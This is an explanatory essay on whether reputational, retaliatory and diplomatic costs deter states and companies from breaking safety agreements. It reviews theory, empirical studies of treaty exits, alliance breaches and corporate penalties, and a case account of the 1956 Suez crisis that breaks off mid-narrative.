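# Do Reputational and Diplomatic Costs Deter Actors from Breaking Signed Safety Agreements?

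## How breaking an agreement can cost the breaker

A safety agreement is a promise to refrain from something dangerous, or to take precautions while doing it. States have signed such promises about nuclear tests, missile defences and borders, and companies that build artificial intelligence have signed them about their models. Few of these promises are backed by a court that can order a signer to comply and enforce the order. Signers still keep most of their international agreements. *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) describes compliance as relatively good in general, though well short of perfect. Why do signers comply when no court can force them to?

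Some scholars think that officials comply by default because they feel obliged to follow rules they regard as legitimate. Others, whom Thompson (2009) calls instrumentalists in *The rational enforcement of international law*, think that governments calculate, and comply when they would lose more than they gain by breaking the agreement. Deterrence belongs to this second view, because an actor is deterred when it holds back from an act that it expects to bring more loss than gain.

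### Three costs, and two distinctions

Breaking an agreement can bring three kinds of cost that are easily confused. Suppose several coastal states sign a treaty on fishing quotas and one of them overfishes. Retaliation is direct punishment by the injured parties or their allies, such as neighbours closing their ports to the offender's boats. A reputational cost is what the breaker loses because others now think its promises less reliable. For example, a distant country negotiating a timber treaty with the overfishing state might insist on inspectors it would otherwise have done without. A diplomatic cost is what governments impose in response to the breach, such as condemnation, isolation or a suspended membership. In this case, the fisheries commission might take away the offender's vote.

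Loss of trust and punishment can look the same from outside, but Downs and Jones offer a way to tell them apart. A government that has lost faith in the breaker protects itself by pulling back from the dealings where another broken promise would hurt it most, while one that wants to coerce the breaker picks the dealings where the breaker will suffer most. By that test, sanctions on Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors were coercion, much like the sanctions on South Africa under apartheid, where no treaty was at issue. The difference matters when designing an agreement, because publicity about who complies should improve behaviour if signers want to protect their reputations, but if they comply out of fear of punishment, it will achieve little unless somebody is willing to punish.

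An actor breaches a commitment by acting against it while still bound by it. An actor withdraws by openly leaving or rewriting the commitment so that it no longer binds. For example, a state that gives notice and leaves a fisheries treaty before sending out its fleet has not broken its promise, even if it catches as many fish as a state that violates the treaty while still a member.

Deterrence also differs from reversal. If a government keeps its fleet in harbour because it fears closed ports, the threat has deterred a breach. If the boats fish for a month and turn back when the ports close, pressure has reversed the breach but can't undo the month's catch. Historians can document a reversal fairly easily, because someone demanded that the boats turn back and someone else gave the order, but a breach that never happened leaves much less evidence.

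### When a breach pays

For a signer that weighs only its own gains and losses, breaking the promise pays when

B > p × (R + Σ dᵗ × L), where the sum runs over the years t = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

B is the signer's gain from breaking the agreement, and p is the chance that others discover the breach and trace it to the signer. R is the immediate retaliation, L is the cooperation the signer loses in each later year, and d is the weight it gives to each year compared with the year before. All of these are the signer's expectations before it acts, so a severe punishment does not deter a signer that did not expect it.

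Suppose the gain B is 10, the retaliation R is 4, the yearly loss L is 3 and d is 0.8, and the losses continue indefinitely. A loss of 3 next year counts as 2.4 today, the same loss a year later counts as 1.92, and the whole series adds up to 12. Adding the retaliation brings the total penalty for discovery to 16. If the chance of discovery is 0.5, the expected penalty is 8, so the breaker still gains from the breach. If the chance is 0.9, the expected penalty is 14.4, which exceeds the gain. The two are equal when the chance is 0.625. Because the chance of discovery can decide the outcome even when the penalty stays the same, much of the argument over safety agreements concerns verification, the means by which others can find out whether a signer is keeping its commitment.

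R is not fully dependable, because each member of the agreement would like another to do the punishing. Punishing harms the punisher, while every member benefits when a cheat is deterred. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma and adds a political cost. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a state that imposes sanctions is defending a rule or pursuing a private quarrel, and they may oppose it. In his model, a state punishes only when the harm it suffers from the breach exceeds the material cost of the sanctions plus the political cost of any opposition it expects. Suppose the breach harms a powerful state by 5, sanctions have a material cost of 3, and the expected opposition has a political cost of 4. The state will not impose sanctions, because their total cost of 7 exceeds the harm of 5. If other governments back the sanctions, the political cost falls to zero and the state will impose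 them, because the harm of 5 exceeds the remaining cost of 3.

A would-be breaker can do the same calculation. If it concludes that nobody will retaliate, R falls to zero, and even with a 0.9 chance of discovery the expected cost is only 10.8, barely above the gain. Thompson is more optimistic, because one large state with enough at stake may bear the whole burden of retaliating, and may consider the long-run value of the rule as well as the harm from this breach.

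### One reputation or several

Theorists disagree most about the future losses, L. The standard view is that breaching any agreement damages the breaker's standing in all its agreements. The political scientist Robert Keohane gave an influential version of this view in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that governments follow rules even when breaking them would serve their short-term interests, partly to keep a reputation for reliability. Keohane also argued that international regimes, the standing sets of rules in a field such as trade, are easier to maintain than to create. This gives governments a further reason for restraint, since a regime they help to wreck may not be rebuilt.

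The legal scholar Andrew Guzman put reputation at the centre of a general theory of compliance. In Opinio Juris' *Opening Comments on How International Law Works* (2008), he sums up the theory as the three Rs: reputation, reciprocity and retaliation. Reciprocity means responding to a broken promise by breaking one's own side of the same agreement. This threat is weak in some fields, because no government will mistreat its own citizens to punish another government for mistreating its own.

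Guzman (2006) explains in *Reputation and International Law* that a state can extract larger concessions in negotiations when others believe its promises. They form this belief by watching whether the state keeps its word when doing so is hard. They learn nothing from promises that are easy to keep, so Iceland would earn no credit for honouring a pact not to invade Lesotho.

A state's reputation changes only when its behavior surprises observers. Suppose observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as compliance costs it no more than 8, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to 3. (These figures are invented; Guzman uses letters.) At a cost of 5, the state with the good reputation loses standing if it breaks the agreement, and the state with the bad reputation gains standing if it complies. At a cost of 20, observers expect both to break the agreement, so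 neither loses standing by doing so, and L is zero.

Reputation may be too weak to hold a safety agreement together, since such agreements tend to matter most when the temptation to break them is very large. Guzman acknowledges that reputation puts "a thumb on the scale" in favour of compliance but that stronger motives can outweigh it. Thompson goes further, arguing that the theory ends up close to the pessimism it was meant to correct, because it gives little reason to expect compliance where vital security interests are at stake, or from pariah states with no good reputation left to lose.

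Downs and Jones had already disputed the idea that a state has a single reputation. Their example is a teenager who is hired to build a website and does it badly. An employer who has known him for years concludes that he is bad at programming but still trusts him to look after the house. Only a stranger would decide that he can't be trusted with anything. States that have dealt with each other for decades judge one another as the long-time employer does.

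Downs and Jones argue that breaking an agreement lowers trust in the breaker's other agreements only if they meet two conditions. First, their compliance costs must respond to shocks similar to those that affect the broken agreement. A recession may push a government to break a trade agreement without affecting whether it keeps a military alliance, so the breach would not lead observers to doubt the alliance. Second, the breaker must value them no more than the agreement it broke, because states drop the agreements they care little about first. When a small group of Haitian security men turned American troops away from Port-au-Prince, an American official lamented the damage to his country's credibility. But Downs and Jones remark that it would never have occurred to German officials that Washington valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally.

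They add that the United States was behind on its United Nations dues while it paid its NATO bills, and that officials in each organisation judged it by its conduct towards them. They also report that the literature contains virtually no examples of a breach in one field ruining a state's reputation in every other. The examples are well chosen, but the theory has to be judged against what researchers have measured across many broken agreements. If the theory is right, the yearly loss could fall from 3 to 1, because most of the breaker's partners see no reason to reconsider, and future losses would then fall from 12 to 4. With retaliation still at 4, the total loss would be 8, which is less than the breaker gains from the breach even if discovery is certain.

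Guzman grants that states may have different reputations in different fields but denies that this makes reputation unimportant. A state with a good name in trade has good reason to protect it there. That seems right, but it also supports most of the sceptic's case, because a state with a poor record in some field has little reputation left to protect in that field. In his 2008 book *How International Law Works*, he compared the damage from breaking an agreement to ripples on a lake, which weaken as they spread. The law professor Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, replied that breaking an agreement in one field can even improve a state's reputation in another. If a Green party wins office and breaks a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, other states may reasonably expect it to keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did.

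On the several-reputations view, the damage from a breach can depend on who is cheated. Where members can single one another out, as in trade pacts and alliances, breaking an agreement with a great power suggests that a state would break one with almost anyone, while cheating a minor partner suggests much less. Downs and Jones therefore conclude that reputation gives the most protection to great powers, which need it least. Where a breach hurts every member alike, as with pollution, what it suggests depends on how much the breaker values the agreement itself.

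### Whose reputation is it?

Calculations like these treat the state as one long-lived person. Brewster objects that governments make the decisions and eventually leave office. A leader who expects to be gone in two years has little reason to count the country's losses after that. In the worked example, counting only two years of losses reduces them from 12 to 4.32. Adding the retaliation brings the total to 8.32, which is too little to deter a breach however good the verification is. A dictator facing a revolt may likewise look only a few months ahead. Leaders who care about their party's future look somewhat further ahead, though the party's need to win elections limits how far.

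The audience may also forgive a new government for what the old one did. Brewster's example is the American detention camp at Guantanamo Bay, where critics accused the Bush administration of breaking the Geneva Conventions. If foreigners blamed that administration's views, the next president could repair the damage quickly. If they blamed the voters, it would take several elections. If they blamed the wide discretion that the constitution gives any president in wartime, only a change to the system or a long record of restraint would help. In that case, no single president would have much reason to worry about the country's reputation, because he could hardly alter it.

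Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, answers Brewster that outsiders understand other countries' domestic politics poorly, and that a new leader will rarely change their estimate of whether a country will comply without new evidence of compliance. He adds that the states the West then found most threatening, among them China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, had kept much the same decision-makers for years. Brewster's argument is therefore strongest for democracies where power changes hands regularly.

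Brewster also objects that the usual reputational penalty, refusing to sign new agreements with the breaker, is poorly suited to safety agreements, because an agreement to limit a shared danger needs the dangerous parties as members. Members of a climate treaty who shut out a heavy polluter would harm the climate more than the original breach did, and Brewster says the same of threats to exclude a state from the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Downs and Jones observe that there are few if any cases of a state tearing up a treaty over a breach and then refusing ever to sign a similar one. After a while, both sides know they would be better off dealing with each other again. The worked example, which assumes that the losses never end, therefore probably overstates the cost of breaking an agreement.

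Written penalties can weaken deterrence. Brewster (2013), in *Pricing Compliance*, argues that a fixed and moderate remedy may make a breach seem permissible, so that other members care mainly about whether the state provides the remedy and little about the breach itself. Suppose the remedy raises R from 4 to 5 but softens disapproval, which lowers L from 3 to 1. The total falls from 16 to 9, which is less than the gain from the breach. A remedy large enough to wipe out the gain has the opposite effect, because it shows that members take the rule seriously. Brewster draws mainly on trade and investment treaties and suggests only that the argument might apply in other fields.

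Brewster complains that scholars rarely say how anyone could measure a reputational cost. They can then explain every kept promise by a high cost and every broken one by a low cost, so no evidence could prove them wrong. The inequality above has the same weakness if an analyst chooses a value for L after seeing whether the agreement was kept.

### A breach as a warning of danger

In the theories so far, a state that breaks an agreement loses future agreements. Blandford thinks these theories overlook a government's greatest fear when a rival breaks an arms or border commitment, which is that the rival will attack. In his view, other states see the breaker as a threat, so they form alliances against it, arm themselves, and refuse informal help such as votes at the United Nations or permission to fly over their territory. The breaker suffers these losses even if it never wants another treaty.

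Blandford borrows from game theory the idea of a focal point, something conspicuous enough that people can coordinate on it without arranging to. A treaty sets a limit in advance, so when a state breaks it, many governments see the same signal at the same moment. They learn that the state does not mean to be bound by limits it once accepted. Blandford adds a finding from psychology that people tend to attribute the unwelcome acts of others to character and their welcome acts to circumstance. So a state that breaks an agreement for sound local reasons cannot count on its rivals to accept them.

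In the worked example, suppose that the breaker loses only 1 a year from lost treaties, as the several-reputations view implies, but another 2 from its neighbours' new weapons and alliances. The yearly loss is then back at 3, and at a 0.9 chance of discovery the breach no longer leaves the breaker better off. Blandford admits that it is hard to tell how much of the neighbours' reaction is to the broken promise and how much is to the weapons themselves, since tanks and missiles are frightening whether or not a treaty forbids them. He argues, for example, that Soviet breaches of the Allies' wartime agreements at the start of the Cold War helped to cement an alliance system favourable to the United States. But the Red Army would have alarmed Western Europe even without those breaches.

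### What to ask of a broken agreement

Three questions help compare cases as different as a canal, a radar and a published corporate policy: who noticed the breach, who could punish it, and what they withheld. Easy and certain discovery makes punishment more likely, and so does a clear commitment, because a vague one lets the breaker deny that it broke anything. An injured party may want to punish the breaker but lack the means, or have the means but find that using them would do itself too much harm. Losing money, supplies, recognition or a seat at the next negotiation hurts some breakers much more than others, and a condemnation that withholds nothing may do very little harm.

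The last question is what the breaker did next. Nearly all states accused of breaking international rules offer some justification, and Morse and Pratt (2019) argue that they do so to limit reputational damage. A government that pleads an exception or disputes the facts is trying to keep L small. A government that stops or reverses the violation may have found the cost higher than it expected.

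## What studies of many broken agreements have found

Researchers cannot observe how other governments would have treated a state if it had kept the promise it broke. Instead, they usually compare the state's dealings with other governments before and after the breach, or compare states that broke promises with states that kept them. Companies are easier to study because a listed company's share price changes within hours of bad news.

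### States that leave treaties

Withdrawals are easier to count than breaches because governments announce them and the United Nations records them. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt compiled the ratifications and exits that the UN's public treaty register lists for 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. There were 74,255 ratifications and 572 cases in which one state left while others remained bound. Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which no other state had left first, because one departure tends to prompt more.

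Schmidt then asked whether other states became less willing to join treaties to which the leaver already belonged. Suppose that each fellow member of the abandoned treaty ratified 1.5 such treaties a year before the exit and 0.5 afterwards, while the rate for similar states outside the treaty fell from 1 to 0.5. The members' rate fell by 1 and the outsiders' by 0.5, so Schmidt's method would attribute the remaining 0.5 to the exit. Subtracting the outsiders' fall removes changes that affected both groups, such as a general loss of enthusiasm for treaties. Schmidt matched members with outsiders that had similar trade, military capability, political systems and past cooperation with the leaver.

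After a country left a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with it over the next seven years than they otherwise would have. The gap was 5.3% after one year and peaked at 9.8% after four. Non-members did not change their behaviour. The effect is small in absolute terms, at little more than one ratification per member. A typical treaty has about 25 members, which together would have ratified 368 treaties with the country in seven years but ratified about 339 after it left.

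The standard theory of reputation has trouble explaining the non-members' apparent indifference. Every government can read the register, so if an exit simply revealed that a state was unreliable, outsiders should have drawn the same conclusion as members. Schmidt argues that direct experience matters more than information. The remaining members have to defend the treaty in public and live with any loss it was meant to prevent. But ratifications are an imprecise measure of trust. Outsiders may have thought less of the leaver and ratified anyway, since a treaty with a hundred parties is usually worth joining even if one of them is unreliable.

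Schmidt also tested the idea that states have several reputations. Leaving any kind of treaty reduced later cooperation in related fields. Leaving an economic or security treaty, which tends to hurt the other members directly, also reduced their cooperation on human rights and the environment. Leaving a human rights or environmental treaty hardly reduced cooperation on economic and security matters. The effect of leaving economic and security treaties on cooperation in the other fields weakened when Schmidt excluded treaties that covered both groups of subjects, so the finding partly supports Downs and Jones. Fellow members reacted more strongly when the departing state was a major power or the treaty had many members.

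The register's main weakness is that it mostly records lawful withdrawals. In 220 of the 222 cases, the timing of the exit matched the treaty's withdrawal clause, and the register omits states that quietly stop complying. Schmidt therefore measured the consequences of withdrawal, and the consequences of a breach could be more severe. Only nine of the exits were from security treaties.

Schmidt looked more closely at one security case, France's departure in 1966 from the agreement governing NATO forces. After President de Gaulle ordered American troops out of France, President Johnson told his officials not to retaliate, but senior American and West German officials still pressed France for extra concessions. NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France from that year, though the rate had recovered by 1972, soon after de Gaulle's death. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador in Paris said that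 his country would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France, which suggests that a state that disappoints its partners may become more attractive to their rivals.

### A powerful state leaves the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

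Schmidt notes that parties to the deal reacted differently from other countries. The remaining parties said that the United States had failed to meet its obligations, and Iran's president said that it had destroyed mutual trust. Japan worried only about whether the deal would survive. Australia's prime minister expressed regret but pointed out that Trump had long promised to leave. The remaining parties could do little to punish Washington beyond complaining. Large European companies pulled out of Iran to keep their access to American banks and customers.

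Leaving the deal had a more concrete consequence for the United States two years later. Resolution 2231 allowed any participant in the deal to notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member could veto that vote. In August 2020 the United States tried to use this procedure, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that a state that had left the deal could no longer use the procedure, and the Council's president declined to act. Washington announced in September that the sanctions were back in force, but most governments treated them as still lifted. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, used the same procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month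 later despite Russian and Chinese objections.

This was a diplomatic cost, but it is weak evidence about reputation. The objectors argued that the United States had given up a right by leaving, and even the most trusted state could have lost it the same way. The episode shows that a state's power is less useful after it leaves an agreement if it later needs the remaining members' consent. But the prospect of losing that right did not keep the United States in the deal.

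### States that break alliances

Alliances are closer to safety agreements than most treaties are, because a country can lose a war if its ally fails to turn up. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, used alliances to look for effects of reputation that earlier studies of international crises had struggled to find. Alliance promises are written down, so they are easier to identify than the promises of leaders in a crisis, who hint and bluff. Gibler found that reputations for keeping alliances affected who formed new alliances and who got into military disputes. He tied reputation to the leader, so his result doesn't show how much of it stays with the country after that leader has gone.

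Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, doubted that the penalty for breaking an alliance was large. They examined 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 to see which later formed new ones. Of the 18 that had broken an alliance, 17 found new allies, compared with 31 of the 42 that had not. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that breaking an alliance helps a state find another.

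A likelier explanation is that powerful states break more alliances and are also more attractive as allies. Kimball and Alatassi cite the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds, who found that major powers were more likely than other states to abandon an ally. Kimball and Alatassi's test also counts a state as forgiven if it found at least one ally in more than half a century, so it can't show whether the state had to wait years or accept worse terms.

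LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, handled the problem better by accounting for power and the circumstances of each violation. They reasoned that observers learn about a state's reliability from a broken alliance only if a reliable state would have kept it. When many states are abandoning their allies at once, as in the late 1930s, even a fairly reliable state may do so, and observers learn less from this than from a desertion in quiet times. This resembles Guzman's argument that only surprising behaviour changes a reputation.

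*How International Reputation Matters* gives each violator an unreliability score, which is higher when fewer other states in its region were breaking alliances. Malta scored 81 for a violation in 1987, and Mali scored 6 for one in 1960. The paper's online appendix reports how well these scores predicted new alliances across 4,794 yearly observations of states. Once the analysis allowed for the time since a state last gained an ally, a simple count of past violations predicted little, but a higher unreliability score still predicted fewer new alliances. The published coefficient implies that a score like Malta's roughly halves a state's odds of gaining an ally in a given year, while a score like Mali's barely changes them. The coefficient is rounded to two decimal places, so the true effect of a high score could be noticeably larger or smaller. For comparison, being a major power roughly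 quadruples the odds.

The penalty for a single violation also fades: the chance of gaining a new ally drops at once, then recovers over about 15 years. If the yearly loss of 3 in the earlier worked example shrinks evenly to nothing over 15 years, it totals about 8.9 instead of 12. With retaliation unchanged, the chance of discovery must then be above roughly 0.77, up from 0.625, for the breach to be a net loss.

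The result is not very robust. When LeVeck and Narang added a measure of the threats each state faced, their sample shrank by more than half, and in one version of the analysis the effect of the unreliability score was no longer distinguishable from zero. A score for the individual leader still predicted fewer alliances, which fits Gibler's emphasis on leaders.

The main penalty for unreliable states may be worse terms in later agreements. Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, found that such states still attract allies but are more likely to end up in alliances with several members, where one member's desertion does less harm. States that sign a two-party alliance with an unreliable partner tend to sign more alliances with others as insurance. Narang and LeVeck also cite the political scientist Michaela Mattes, who found that states write more precise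 treaties with unreliable partners and build more joint military institutions into them. Crescenzi and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, found that governments consider a potential ally's record alongside their own immediate needs. A state that badly needs an unreliable ally will still sign, but it will ask for more protection.

Counts of treaties and alliances also leave out the rearmament and lost informal help that Blandford emphasises.

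### What observers conclude and what breakers fear

A government's guess about its reputation may matter more for deterrence than the reputation itself. A researcher measured both with matching survey experiments in the United States and South Korea. American respondents read a fictional story in which South Korea had signed a security treaty that required humane treatment of prisoners of war. Some read that monitors had found South Korea torturing captured North Korean agents, while others read that it had treated them properly. Both groups then judged whether South Korea would keep a new agreement to protect historical monuments in wartime. South Koreans read the same story and guessed how Americans would judge their country.

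Americans who read about torture had less faith in a new agreement, but the effect was weaker when the agreement's subject was further from that of the original breach. South Koreans expected the distrust to spread to other fields much more than it did. If governments also overestimate this spread, they will avoid some breaches for fear of a penalty that would not have followed.

Members of the public were asked about a hypothetical case, though, and the two countries are close allies. Americans might be less forgiving of an adversary. In a later experiment on relations between China and Japan, 1,515 American adults did lower their opinion of a country that broke a commitment to peace, especially when it was a rival of the United States, but they still wanted to cooperate with it on matters of shared concern.

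It is also unclear how public disapproval would influence a government. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, reviews survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which respondents opposed a policy more strongly once they learned that it violated international law. She warns that such opinions do not translate easily into pressure at elections. A withdrawal may also reduce public support for the agreement itself. In Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026), Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate report surveys from before and after the United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in January 2025. Support for the agreement among Republicans fell by 9.3 percentage points. Many of the president's supporters seem to have taken his decision as a sign that the agreement was not worth much. In Argentina, news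 of the American exit had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement.

Governments also try to influence what observers conclude. Morse and Pratt point out that a violation damages a government's reputation only if someone detects and publicises it, and the audience holds the government responsible, expects it to offend again and treats it differently as a result. An accused government can disrupt this process at several points, and it begins by trying to avoid responsibility. A government that values the agreement and its institutions tends to call the violation an accident, because attacking the monitors would weaken something it wants to keep. A government that values them less is more likely to call the monitors biased.

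Sweden sent two asylum seekers to Egypt in 2001, where the authorities tortured them. When the UN Human Rights Committee found that Sweden had violated its obligations, Swedish officials largely accepted the finding but put most of the blame on Egypt, which had assured them that it would not mistreat the men. Kyrgyzstan sent a group of asylum seekers to Uzbekistan in 2006, where they were also tortured. It defended breaking one agreement by arguing that another, a regional security pact, had required it to send them.

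If denying responsibility fails, a government can play down the violation or promise to do better. Morse and Pratt expect it to apologise mainly when its own citizens are angry. Their case studies of Sweden and Israel illustrate these tactics but do not measure how well they protect a government's reputation. The cases do suggest that statistical studies find modest penalties partly because some violators use such tactics to avoid being penalised.

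### Companies and the people they harm

Researchers can estimate the financial cost of lost trust for companies. They take the fall in a company's share price when news of its misconduct breaks and subtract the part that reflects fines, damages and other legal costs. If the company published false accounts, they also subtract the part that merely corrects an inflated price. They attribute the rest to reputation, meaning the future profits that investors expect the company to lose because customers, lenders and suppliers trust it less.

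*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by John Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, measured the losses of 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and about $3.08 more. Expected legal penalties accounted for 36 cents of the extra loss and damaged reputation for $2.71.

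News about American misconduct cases often leaks out over years, which makes it hard to tell exactly when investors learned what. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo avoided this problem by studying cases in Britain, where the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange announced nothing until they imposed a penalty. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. They found these losses when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but not when it had harmed third parties, people with whom the company had no dealings.

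In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly examined 478 violations by listed American companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by about as much as the companies could expect to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, so reputation explained little or none of the fall.

Two invented companies show why the difference is so large. A bank secretly overcharges its customers and pays a $5 million fine. Some customers leave, which reduces its profit by $3 million every year. Investors who discount future profits at 10% a year value that permanent loss at $30 million, so the bank's market value falls by $35 million, seven times the fine. A chemical company poisons a river and pays $5 million in fines and $5 million for the clean-up. Its customers still get the same solvent at the same price, and the spill gives them no reason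 to expect a faulty delivery. The people who lived by the river can't take their business elsewhere, because they never bought anything from the company. Its market value therefore falls by $10 million, the fines plus the clean-up.

Harm to third parties can still hurt a company commercially if customers boycott it, employees leave, or lenders worry about lawsuits. The averages for polluters suggest that this has not usually happened on a scale that investors notice. That is discouraging for safety agreements, which often protect people who have no dealings with the signer. States differ somewhat because a government can retaliate on behalf of citizens who could do nothing alone, whereas people harmed by a company mostly depend on regulators and courts.

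In all these studies, the researchers count any loss they can't otherwise explain as reputational, so their estimates may include other kinds of loss. A bank that stops overcharging, for example, loses that income even if every customer forgives it. The comparison between kinds of victim is more reliable than any single multiple, because this error could explain the gap only if it inflated the estimates for harm to customers much more than those for harm to bystanders.

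Despite the risk of such large losses, 585 companies falsified their accounts. Some executives presumably expected nobody to find out. Some may have gained from a higher share price and left most of the later loss to shareholders. Brewster's objection about leaders who soon leave office also applies to these executives.

None of these companies had broken a safety agreement it had volunteered to sign. The closest evidence on companies that did comes from Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in the late 1980s. A 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association required its members to adopt the code, but in the early years there were no outside audits and the association did not expel members that fell short.

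In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the figures that American plants report to the government and allowed for differences in size and type of production. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with dirtier plants were also more likely to belong. A member that did little could still benefit from the industry's better image, because the whole industry shared the benefit of any one member's spending.

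King and Lenox could not assign companies to the code at random, and the code covered more than emissions. It may also have encouraged non-members to improve, which would hide some of its effect. Still, signing publicly did not lead to better average performance when members had little to fear from ignoring the code.

### The breaches that never happened

All these studies look only at actors that broke an agreement, and those actors are not a fair sample of everyone who was tempted to. Suppose that a hundred governments could each gain 10 by breaking an agreement. Eighty expect a penalty of 16 and hold back. The other twenty expect a penalty of 4 and break it. A researcher who averages the penalties for the twenty breaches will report a cost of 4 and may conclude that the threat was weak. But the average penalty facing all hundred governments was 13.6, and the threat deterred eighty of them.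 The data leave out those eighty because, without a breach, there is no date or share-price fall to record.

This selection problem makes deterrence look weaker than it is, and it also complicates the finding about third-party harm. A company that would lose customers for polluting a river has good reason not to do it, so the companies that do pollute may disproportionately be those whose customers don't mind. In that case, the average loss among polluters understates what a company with less tolerant customers would lose. Gibler cites the same kind of problem as a reason earlier statistical tests of reputation in crises were inconclusive.

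The bias can run the other way when researchers study compliance. States choose which treaties to join, and many join those that require what they already intended to do. Schmidt's data contain fewer than one unilateral exit for every hundred ratifications. Governments may rarely leave because they fear the consequences, or because most treaties require too little to be worth leaving. Simmons writes that almost all studies of how treaties affect behaviour face difficulties of this kind, and that the statistical remedies are highly imperfect.

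Better evidence would compare actors that had similar temptations but expected different penalties, and some of the alliance research that Kimball and Alatassi summarise comes close. States honoured about three-quarters of their alliance commitments when war tested them. Leeds examined alliances between 1816 and 1944 and found that major powers were likely to break promises to minor ones, while minor powers tended to keep their promises to major ones. Democracies, where voters can remove a leader who embarrasses them, broke fewer promises than other states. Both patterns fit the idea that fear of the consequences restrains governments, although weak states and democracies may also want different things from an alliance than other states do.

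Later work by Leeds and her colleagues found that a new leader with a different base of support made an opportunistic break nearly four times as likely in non-democracies, but had no observable effect in democracies. This bears on Brewster's claim that a state's promises are only as good as its current leader's incentives. Something other than the leader's own reputation seems to hold democratic governments to their alliances. It could be voters, legislatures or interests that stay the same after an election.

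When an ally's military strength changed significantly, the risk that one side would break the alliance for its own advantage also rose, by 152%. Such changes alter both what a state gains by breaking its promise and what it expects to lose, and the statistics cannot fully separate the two. To tell whether a particular government considered the likely losses and held back, historians need records of what its leaders expected at the time.

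## Suez, 1956: Britain and France withdraw under financial pressure

On 26 July 1956 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, which carried much of Western Europe's oil. Three months later Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt. The fighting lasted nine days. The United States refused to help Britain defend its currency while British and French troops stayed in Egypt, and the last of them left on 22 December. American officials discussed the refusal in private meetings whose minutes are now public, so their reasons are unusually well known.

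### The promises and the excuses

The three invaders, Britain, France and Israel, all belonged to the United Nations, whose Charter bans the use of force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Israel had also signed an armistice with Egypt on 24 February 1949, in which each side promised to keep its troops behind an agreed line. In the Tripartite Declaration of May 1950, Britain, France and the United States promised to act at once, inside and outside the UN, if they found a state in the region preparing to violate a frontier or an armistice line. The declaration was a statement of policy and less binding than a treaty, but Britain and France were now helping Israel to cross a line they had promised to protect.

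All three invaders had complaints against Egypt. Britain and France together owned most of the canal company's shares, and they argued that such a vital route should stay under international control. But a government may generally nationalise a company on its own territory if it pays the owners, and Nasser offered to pay. Egypt also kept the canal open to British and French ships until the invasion. Israel had stronger grounds, because Egypt barred Israeli ships from the canal despite a 1951 Security Council resolution and blocked their route to the Red Sea through the Strait of Tiran. Armed raiders also crossed into Israel from Egyptian-held territory, and Israel said it was acting in self-defence.

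Britain and France claimed to be separating the Israeli and Egyptian armies and protecting shipping. Breuss-Burgess's *The Eyes of the World Are Upon You* describes this "police action" as a pretext. On 24 October, Britain, France and Israel had secretly agreed at Sèvres, outside Paris, that Israel would attack first and that Britain and France would then step in. Britain and France therefore had their excuse ready before the fighting began, whereas governments accused of a breach usually look for one afterwards.

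### From the invasion to the ceasefire

Israeli troops entered Egypt's Sinai peninsula on 29 October. The next day Britain and France gave both sides twelve hours to move ten miles back from the canal. Israeli troops were still farther away than that, so they could obey the ultimatum and still advance, while Egypt would have had to retreat within its own territory. Egypt refused, and on 31 October British and French aircraft began bombing its airfields.

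The Security Council was already deadlocked because Britain and France had vetoed two resolutions on 30 October, first an American and then a Soviet one, calling on Israel to withdraw its troops. But in 1950, when Soviet vetoes were blocking action over Korea, the General Assembly had adopted the Uniting for Peace procedure. It allowed any seven of the Council's eleven members to call the Assembly, where no state has a veto, into emergency session within 24 hours. Permanent members could not veto the call because it counted as a procedural question. According to the United Nations University's *Cases of Practice*, the Council voted for an emergency session by seven to two, with two abstentions. Britain and France cast the two votes against. It was the first such session, and the Council used the same procedure over Ukraine in 2022.

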